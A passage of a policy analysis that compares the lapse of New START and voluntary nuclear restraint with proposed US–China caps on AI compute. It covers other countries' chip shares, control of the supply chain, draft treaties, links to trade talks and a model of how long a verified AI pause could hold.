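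The institute's objection applies better to a ten-year treaty than to a one-year pledge. China could not have caught up in twelve months, and the United States could have used the time to prepare to add warheads later. But accepting would have been somewhat difficult politically, because Trump would have been extending the life of a treaty he disliked, with a partner that was refusing inspections.

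Trump's public comments changed several times. In July 2025 he called the loss of nuclear restrictions "a big problem for the world" and said his administration was starting to work on it. On 5 October he said Putin's proposal "sounds like a good idea to me". In January he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement that included more countries. Kimball (2026) noted in *Trump on New START* that the administration had not presented a strategy for negotiating such an agreement.

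The Russian Foreign Ministry said on 4 February 2026 that it had still received no formal US answer to Russia's proposal. That day Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeated that real arms control was impossible without China. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, urged the United States to "respond positively" to the proposal, Liang reported. The proposal would have limited the larger US and Russian arsenals but not China's.

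### The expiry

When New START ended on 5 February 2026, American and Russian officials were meeting in Abu Dhabi, mainly to discuss Ukraine. The news site Axios reported that they had talked about informally observing the treaty's limits for another six months while they resumed negotiations. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not.

Trump then called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) treated this as a rejection of Putin's offer, although Trump's press secretary said that talks with Russia would continue. Twelve days later, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department arms control official, was asked about the six-month arrangement. He said, "I know of no such agreement," and added that the matter was "still in the President's hands", according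 to the Arms Control Association.

Six months is short for this kind of pledge, given how long it takes to add warheads to submarines. A country that began preparing when the pledge took effect could have been ready to exceed the limits soon after it expired.

Lavrov settled Russia's position on 11 February, when he told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them, and that he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to do so. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also describes the pledge as conditional. Unlike Putin's offer, which would have run out in February 2027, Lavrov's pledge has no end date. It is a unilateral policy, and the United States has promised nothing in return.

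### Conduct since February 2026

By early December 2026, no public evidence showed that either country had deployed more warheads than New START allowed. Some of the best evidence that the United States had not done so comes from Russian complaints. In July, the Moscow business newspaper Vedomosti reported, Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race after it refused to observe the limits voluntarily. In August, according to Lenta.ru, he said that the United States wanted to negotiate from a position of strength and reserved the right to exceed the limits at any time and to resume nuclear tests. Ryabkov had every reason to accuse the United States of already exceeding the limits if he thought it had, but he complained only about what it might do.

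American officials have kept that option open, as DiNanno did in his February speech.

The clearest sign of a change would be reopened launch tubes on American submarines. To comply with New START, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. According to TWZ, Russian officials had long complained that they could not regularly check that the tubes stayed disabled. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them, with work allowed from 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to face considerable opposition inside the government and to take months, if not years.

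The 56 tubes would carry 224 to 280 warheads at the present average of four or five on each missile. Reopening them would also affect the treaty's limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The United States declared exactly 800 in March 2023, so reopening even one tube would exceed that limit unless it retired another launcher or bomber, and would give Russia a reason to end its pledge. No public report shows that the Navy has reopened one.

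American missile defence could also end Russia's restraint. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that some Russian officials have linked their willingness to maintain the limits to new American defences. Lavrov mentioned only the number of American weapons in his pledge, so Moscow would have to change its terms to abandon the limits over missile defence.

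Some older agreements remain. In June, according to Vesti, Ryabkov said the two countries' hotlines still worked and Russia did not intend to dismantle the arrangements covering ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises. These measures reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but do not limit weapons.

The political position has hardly changed since February. On 1 October, Putin said Russia was not against talks on strategic weapons but had received no reply to its proposals, Vedomosti reported. The declaration he signed with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen seven weeks later set no date for their dialogue on nuclear risks. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

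### Holding a ceiling or lowering it

The two countries have observed strategic limits without a treaty in force several times, including during the 14 months between START and New START.

| Arrangement | Period | Inspections | Effect on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and SALT II limits | 1977–1986 | None | Mostly held the number of launchers; warheads grew |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Since 1991 | None | Thousands of tactical weapons removed; Russian cuts disputed |
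| START limits after expiry | 2009–2011 | None | No build-up before New START took effect |
| New START limits during Russia's suspension | 2023–2026 | None | Held, with a possible small Russian excess |
| New START limits after expiry | Since February 2026 | None | No known excess by early December 2026 |

*Voluntary restraint by Washington and Moscow. New START was still legally in force during Russia's suspension.*

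None of the efforts to observe old strategic limits led to lower ones, but voluntary decisions have reduced strategic forces in other circumstances. In November 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, and said he did not need a treaty to do so. Putin wanted one, and the Moscow Treaty adopted Bush's figures six months later. As in 1991, an American president had decided that he could do without the weapons and did not wait for an agreement to cut them.

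In 2013, Obama concluded that the United States could give up several hundred deployed strategic warheads, but he made the cut depend on Russia. A unilateral reduction was probably the only way to get below New START's limit of 1,550 that year. It might not have changed Russia's forces, since Russia wanted to keep its new missiles. A later president worried about China could also have reversed it.

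Voluntary limits can last for years without inspectors if they apply to things that satellites can count. The SALT limits applied to silos, submarine launchers and bombers, and they lasted until an American bomber programme exceeded them. New START's limits on missiles and launchers could work similarly. Its warhead limit is much harder to check from a distance, and both countries could exceed it by adding warheads to their existing missiles, without building anything satellites would detect.

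The treaty's expiry also ended each side's promise not to hide its forces from the other's satellites. The Federation of American Scientists describes a possible remedy in which the two countries would cooperate to make remote monitoring easier. They could verify the number of fixed, mobile and submarine launchers and track bombers without letting inspectors in. This could make a voluntary limit on launchers fairly dependable, but each side would still largely have to trust the other about the number of warheads on each missile.

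## Would other countries' computing power limit US–China cuts in AI compute?

Some AI researchers want the United States and China to limit compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, because they fear that people could lose control of systems far more capable than today's. A deal would raise a version of Russia's complaint about British and French warheads, since the two countries would be cutting while all others remained free to build. Britain and France together have about an eighth as many warheads as Russia, whereas by one estimate the countries outside a US–China deal have almost twice as much AI compute as China.

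But those countries depend on a few firms for their chips, and the United States and China might be able to cut off the supply. Washington and Moscow never had similar control over the supply of French warheads.

### What a compute cap would limit

Developers train AI models by running a vast number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the chips a party may hold or on the computation it may use to train an AI system. Governments could also limit data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the centres draw. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes total computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), from processing speed, counted in FLOP per second. A training cap limits the total computation used for one model, while a cap on chips limits how fast a whole country can compute. Because chips differ in capacity, analysts convert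 them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them.

No two countries have agreed to a compute cap, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty containing one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft starts with the United States and China because most of the advanced AI development happens there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

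### How cuts would change the shares

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated national shares of AI compute from customs records and domestic production figures. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

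If the others hold a share *o* of the world's compute, and the United States and China both cut their holdings by a fraction *c*, the others' new share is:

o / [o + (1 − o)(1 − c)]

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which the United States has 72, China has 10 and other countries have 18. If the United States and China both halve their holdings and the others keep theirs, the others' share rises to 31 percent, or 18 of 59 units. If both cut by nine tenths, it rises to 69 percent, or 18 of 26.2 units.

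The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of other countries' share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China, which leaves 10 percent for the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that the rest of the world would have about 2 percent in 2026.

| Estimate | Others' share now | Both cut by a third | Both cut by half | Both cut by nine tenths |
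|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 18% | 25% | 31% | 69% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 10% | 14% | 18% | 53% |
| AI Futures Project | 2% | 3% | 4% | 17% |

*Other countries' share of world AI compute, if they neither add nor lose chips. Illustrative.*

A cut of a third, like the one Obama offered Russia, would make little difference under any of these estimates. Outsiders would matter more if the cuts were very deep or if they kept buying computing power. If they doubled their holdings while the United States and China halved theirs, their share of the total would rise from 18 percent, Epoch AI's estimate, to 47 percent.

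### Whose chips are they?

Epoch AI's 18 percent figure is based on where chips are located, and American companies own many chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting data centres in every country. The owner of a chip is also not always its user, since most of the leading AI developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026).

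Negotiators would therefore have to decide which country's total each chip counts toward. If the cap covered only chips on American soil, Microsoft could avoid it by building data centers in Abu Dhabi. If it covered everything American companies own, much of the outsiders' 18 percent would fall under the American limit, and the cuts would change the shares less than the table suggests.

China's total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute. Chinese companies also rent capacity in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow. Some of the compute in Malaysia, for example, may serve Chinese customers, so counting it as Malaysia's would understate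 what China can use.

The effect of a cap also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of world compute at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Under equal caps in gigawatts, China could therefore do less computing than the United States.

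### Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, mostly in the Nordic countries. The Europe 2031 forecast expects European capacity to grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with more than a third of it in France. Other countries have announced projects of a gigawatt or more that add up to almost 24 gigawatts:

| Country | Announced projects of 1 GW or more |
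|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity at the start of 2026. Companies may never finish some of the planned data center projects. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the public AI investment that CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks.

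The Gulf projects show how difficult counting chips could become. Under a deal announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates may buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* says the Emirati company G42 would reportedly receive a fifth of them and American companies operating there the rest. Even G42's 100,000 chips a year would be substantial, since training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

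Washington has some control over these chips because it can withhold export licences. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites the Emirates as a country that accepted political and security conditions for access to American AI. But Just Security warns that if AI became important enough, a Gulf government might try to seize American-owned chips on its territory.

### Cutting off the supply

A country that wants to build advanced AI chips needs help from several others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, describes how few companies make up the supply chain. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and an American one make most of the specialised memory.

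If those suppliers sold only to members of an agreement, outsiders would be left with the chips they already had, which wear out and become obsolete. China's experience suggests that replacing them would be hard. Huawei has a huge home market and strong state support, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The United States has already tried to ration chips worldwide. In its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes as a complex regulation of chip exports to most countries. Days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, then made its Gulf chip deals the same month. A compute cap would require the American government to refuse such sales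 for years.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* objected that the rule could drive countries towards an alternative set of AI products centred on China. This danger would be smaller under a joint agreement, because China would help enforce the restrictions. Smuggling would still be a problem. If 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China while Washington was trying to stop them, determined outsiders could probably obtain tens of thousands. Barnett also points out that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it began.

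The bigger difficulty is that the United States and China do not own most of the supply chain. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to give up profitable exports and accept limits on their own use of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, calls AI chip-making places outside the two countries "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that these governments have their own interests and leverage. They would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology.

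Washington has considerable power over these countries. Its export rules reach some foreign equipment made with American technology, and several of these governments rely on the United States for defence. But American companies also depend on these countries, because they cannot quickly replace ASML or Korean memory. Friedman's account seems closer to the truth. A supply cutoff would probably work only if these countries joined from the start and had a real say in the terms.

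### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would limit training but let countries hold any number of chips under supervision. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

Those numbers fit together. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. At half that speed, 16 of them would need four years to reach the ban. A non-member with more chips would need much less time:

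| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 400 years | 6.4 years | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4,000 years | 64 years | 234 days |

*Time to complete a training run at half the chips' peak speed. Illustrative.*

At the prices Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million in 2025, so almost any government could afford to exceed the draft's limit if it could get the chips. That government would not immediately be ahead, because developers had already trained models with several times 10^24 FLOP by 2025, but it could keep advancing while the members did not.

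This is why the draft is strict with outsiders. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Eighteen percent of that would be at least 2.7 million. Even if 99 percent of these came under supervision, the remaining 27,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

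MIRI lists other ways outsiders could undermine the agreement. Members might hide forbidden research in non-member countries, and some of the few researchers able to advance the field might move there. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut competitors that had to pay for monitoring, giving those competitors a reason to lobby against joining.

Under the draft, members would get access to supervised computing clusters, and MIRI suggests giving poorer members financial and technical help. Countries that stayed out would lose their chip supply and might face bans on the AI services they sell. If a country appeared to be approaching superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

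MIRI compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway, and argue that a single failure with superintelligence could be catastrophic. Their last resort, sabotaging data centres, would be very dangerous in France, India or Russia because those countries have nuclear weapons, so Washington and Beijing would need to persuade all three to join.

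### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. After a pause, the two countries resume training under shared limits on AI capabilities. They keep adding chips, so Plan A does not reduce anyone's stock.

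Other countries join later. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The post adds that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI. But Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the agreement should ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of their interview with him.

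The low estimate of other countries' compute may explain why they play such a small part in the scenario. An earlier version of the Europe 2031 forecast attributes the 2 percent figure in the table above to the AI Futures Project. If other countries had 2 percent of the world's chips, the US and Chinese governments could mostly ignore them, but at 18 percent they would have more than China.

Plan A also needs territory in some outside countries. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily threaten them if the deal collapsed. Friedman objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations. Canada and Mongolia would risk a foreign attack, and it is hard to see why they would accept that without a vote.

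### What could the others do?

Middle powers, mid-sized economies between superpowers and small states, have their own reasons to want compute. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the company could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the order.

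One option is for other countries to build AI together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, finds that Europe and other mid-sized economies could probably pool enough compute to produce advanced models within a few years, though keeping up with the leaders would take much more investment. Brookings is more cautious and recommends shared training runs and computing centres that would give these countries alternatives, without trying to match the United States or China. It thinks even this would require several hundred billion dollars, while European and national programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions.

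Pooling would also depend on American chips. Japan's planned Noetra cluster, for example, will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings warns that the US government could respond to an independent effort by adding conditions to its chip licences.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers form a coalition to stop the race to build it. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members and press other countries, including the superpowers, to accept inspections. The coalition would have significant leverage if it included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. But the United States could retaliate against each member separately, and those three rely heavily on American protection or trade.

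*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a less confrontational arrangement, in which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. A middle power could then keep building under the same rules as everyone else, which it would probably find easier to accept than observer status in a US–China deal.

### When would outsiders' compute set a floor?

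If the United States and China capped their AI chips, other countries' holdings would become an obstacle for China long before they became one for the United States. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States could cut its holdings by three-quarters before they fell to the combined total of all other countries. China's holdings are already below that total, and halving them would leave China roughly level with Europe alone. Many of the other countries are also American allies, so China could reasonably ask the United States to count their chips with its own.

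An equal ceiling, like New START's, would avoid some of this. If the United States cut to China's present level and China cut nothing, each would have 10 units and the outsiders would have 18. China would gain a great deal, but the United States would give up 86 percent of its compute, and the outsiders would hold almost half of what remained. Washington would be very unlikely to agree unless other countries accepted limits too.

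These totals exaggerate the other countries' strength because dozens of governments and companies control the chips. To compete with either superpower, these owners would have to combine their chips in a few large clusters or use distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites. Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways a developer could get around limits on large clusters. Europe's 5 percent would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025, but no single owner could devote them all to one model.

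A training cap would be vulnerable much sooner. The outsiders' share of computing power would hardly matter, since one country with a few thousand unmonitored chips could exceed a low limit. Fewer countries could exceed a higher limit, but it would also allow the members to train more dangerous systems.

Control over supply could keep either kind of cap workable for some time. Outsiders are unlikely to develop their own advanced chipmaking soon, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A group that included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be the exception, because those countries already have most of the factories and equipment.

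Better algorithms are harder to control than chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 FLOP after about four years at the slowest of those rates, or after a little over one year at the fastest. A country with 1,000 H100s could then train that model in 23 days, compared with more than six years today.

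MIRI expects that a country with little compute would need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage this way. Its draft would also forbid members from funding or teaching the relevant research anywhere. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. If so, a country could become a threat with the chips it already has. Another reader replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of compute, which would mean that cutting off outsiders' chips would also slow their algorithmic progress.

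## What else could stop limits on AI compute from tightening?

Even if every country that makes advanced chips joined a compute cap, Washington and Beijing might never lower it. Either government could make a lower cap depend on settling other disputes, as Russia did with nuclear talks. Developers could also find ways to build stronger AI with the chips they were still allowed. And if the two countries paused AI research but kept adding chips, each would have less and less time to react if the other secretly resumed.

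### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and each meeting produced something on AI.

| Meeting | AI result | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between the two governments | Agenda and delegations |
| Washington, September | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and more talks in November | Which incidents count |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | What either phrase requires |

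After the Beijing meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). In September the two governments described the incident channel in almost the same words, though the White House used Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". By mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

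We know about the Shenzhen results mainly from American accounts. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in 2024 about keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

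None of this limits compute, and Trump has shown no wish to limit it. In September he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always stay "under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026)). Xi's phrase sounds more favourable to limits but doesn't commit China to anything specific. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations meant to "control and suppress" the technology.

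### Chips, rare earths, tariffs and Taiwan

China would most likely want relief from American export controls in return for a compute cap. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. On 16 November, the Commerce Department also tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Data centres that serve them must now identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

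Negotiators would find it hard to keep US export controls on chips out of talks on a compute cap. Most of Russia's conditions for resuming the plutonium agreement had nothing to do with plutonium, but the export ban is directly relevant to a cap because it already limits China's compute without limiting America's. China could fairly ask why it should accept a second limit while the first remains. The United States could reply that if it lifted the ban first, China would stockpile chips before the cap began.

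China can apply pressure with rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and that in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels". The two leaders extended a truce on the tariffs that month, but by only two months. Reuters reported that the truce's future would probably depend on a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

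A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt talks at any time. In May, China's foreign ministry quoted Xi as calling Taiwan the most important issue between China and the United States and warning of "clashes" if they handled it badly, according to Fox News. In 2024, China suspended nuclear consultations over American arms sales to the island. Talks on compute would be even more vulnerable to such a dispute, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI processors.

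### Should AI safety stay out of trade talks?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should refuse to trade looser chip controls for Chinese action on safety. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he writes that safety work needs a sustained desire to solve the problem, so a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and testing methods.

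MacCarthy and Schonander also want export controls kept out of the talks. They point to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Their case is persuasive for exchanges about testing, which help a country even if its rival does nothing. It is much weaker for a compute cap, because a government that cuts its chips falls behind unless its rival cuts too. Acting in parallel worked for tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 because Washington and Moscow already wanted to get rid of them, but neither the United States nor China wants less compute.

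Linking a cap to another issue could make it acceptable to a country that would otherwise lose from it. Suppose China would gain 5 units from a cap and the United States would lose 2, while the United States would gain 4 from freer Chinese rare-earth exports and China would lose 1. Each country would reject the measure that hurts it if that measure were offered alone, but both would gain from the package, the United States by 2 units and China by 4.

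The US and Chinese governments already have the same teams handle AI and trade. They held their first AI dialogue of the year in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as an advantage because the trade teams meet often and their channel is fairly stable. It predicts that the AI talks will move towards export controls as well as model governance.

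A quarrel over any part of a package could end all of it. A compute cap would have to last for years, so it would be fragile if it depended on a tariff truce that needs renewing every few months. It would be safer to bargain across several issues to get the cap signed, then run it separately from the other issues. New START's inspections survived the annexation of Crimea that way, but not the full-scale war in Ukraine.

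The Shenzhen meeting is only weak evidence that Washington and Beijing can keep AI separate from their other disputes. They agreed on guardrails three days after the new chip rules, but the promises required neither side to give anything up.

### Getting more from fewer chips

A cap on chips would slow AI research by a smaller percentage than it cut compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University assumes that an AI developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace of research. Under that assumption, losing a third of that compute would slow research by 18 percent.

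A developer could lose even less by serving fewer customers. In Gan's scenario, a developer working at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for research on more capable models, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The last column below shows what happens if it shifts as much compute as it needs from customers to research.

| Cut in total compute | Research slows by, same shares | Research slows by, customers cut first |
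|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 0% |
| One half | 29% | 3% |
| Nine tenths | 68% | 56% |

*Illustrative, using Gan's assumptions and keeping 5 percent of the remaining compute for safety.*

After a one-third cut, customers would have only 30 percent of the compute they had before. Few companies would choose to lose that much business, but a government that wanted to win a race could pay them to. A cap on total chips could therefore hurt ordinary AI users badly while barely slowing the research that worries the cap's supporters.

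A cap on training runs has a different loophole. A developer can run a finished model for longer on each problem or run many copies of it together, and neither counts as training. Limiting the chips themselves would cover this use, so the rules would probably need to limit both training runs and chips.

Developers can also change how they train models. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested judging this by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding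 successful results.

Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor that such a limit would bind, though he also published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. His objection applies less to a compute cap, which could include the calculations used in reinforcement learning along with the rest of training. But under a cap, developers would still benefit from any method that got more out of each calculation.

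### Are better algorithms like missile defences?

Better algorithms make a developer's own chips more useful but do not damage a rival's, whereas interceptors and precision missiles can destroy a rival's weapons. If both countries learn the same methods, neither needs more chips to stay level. Progress in algorithms is therefore a weaker reason to refuse a lower compute cap than a rival's 500 interceptors would be to refuse a lower warhead limit.

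A fixed cap on training compute weakens over time because the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, it falls by two-thirds each year, so negotiators would have to lower the cap just as fast to hold abilities constant. By contrast, New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads restrained each side about as much in 2026 as in 2011.

The comparison with missile defence is closer if one country has better algorithms and keeps them secret. The other would then need more chips to keep up, so it might refuse a cut. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less compute than American researchers have. If the United States accepted equal compute, it would give up its clearest advantage and have to compete on algorithms alone. Inspectors could not count algorithms, whereas a missile shield would take several years to build and be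 visible by satellite.

### How a pause could become harder to keep

Gan asks how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it stop making AI more capable for 36 months. They continue safety research and keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months.

If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than the original six months because the follower gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and has fewer of these left to learn as it catches up. If it waited a year before cheating, it would have more chips and need only 8.6 months. After two years it would need 5.7 months, even though the gap in ability would not have changed.

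Monitoring has to make cheating unprofitable without costing more than the pause is worth. In the model this requires:

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

A country gains C from cooperating, T from cheating successfully and R from an open race. It has w months to discover cheating and respond, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, measured as the monthly rate at which it would uncover a secret programme. The right side is the most monitoring a country would accept.

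Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2, R at 1 and η at 27. The two sides are then equal when w, the follower's catch-up time, is 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and from then on the burden of deterring the follower would exceed the value of the agreement.

| Change to the assumptions | Catch-up time at the start | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
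| Monitoring costs half as much | 12 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12 months | Never possible |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 12 months | Month 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never possible |

*Gan's results for a 36-month pause. After month 31.8 the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies.*

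These dates are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, which determine C, T and R. The result also depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In the main example, the pause ends and the original leader still reaches the most advanced level first, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would gain little by cheating.

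The monitoring may also be too weak to reassure a nervous government. Even with the minimum monitoring that deters cheating, a secret programme started on the first day would have a 68 percent chance of going undetected until it caught up. The model includes only the financial cost of monitoring and omits the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors would learn a country's secrets.

The dates depend heavily on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. If an open race carried an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to resume would become believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. These dates are less reliable than the general finding that if compute keeps growing during a pause, each side has less time to respond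 to cheating.

### Would equal limits make cheating easier?

New START set the same ceilings for both countries, and China would probably want equality in a compute treaty too. But in Gan's model, deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such an agreement begin, but by the same formulas it would last only about five months.

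This result assumes that China gains compute. If the United States cut its compute to China's present level, China would need just as long as before to reach the frozen American frontier. A ceiling between the two countries' present levels would be riskier, because China could build up to it, much as Russia did under New START's warhead ceiling after 2018.

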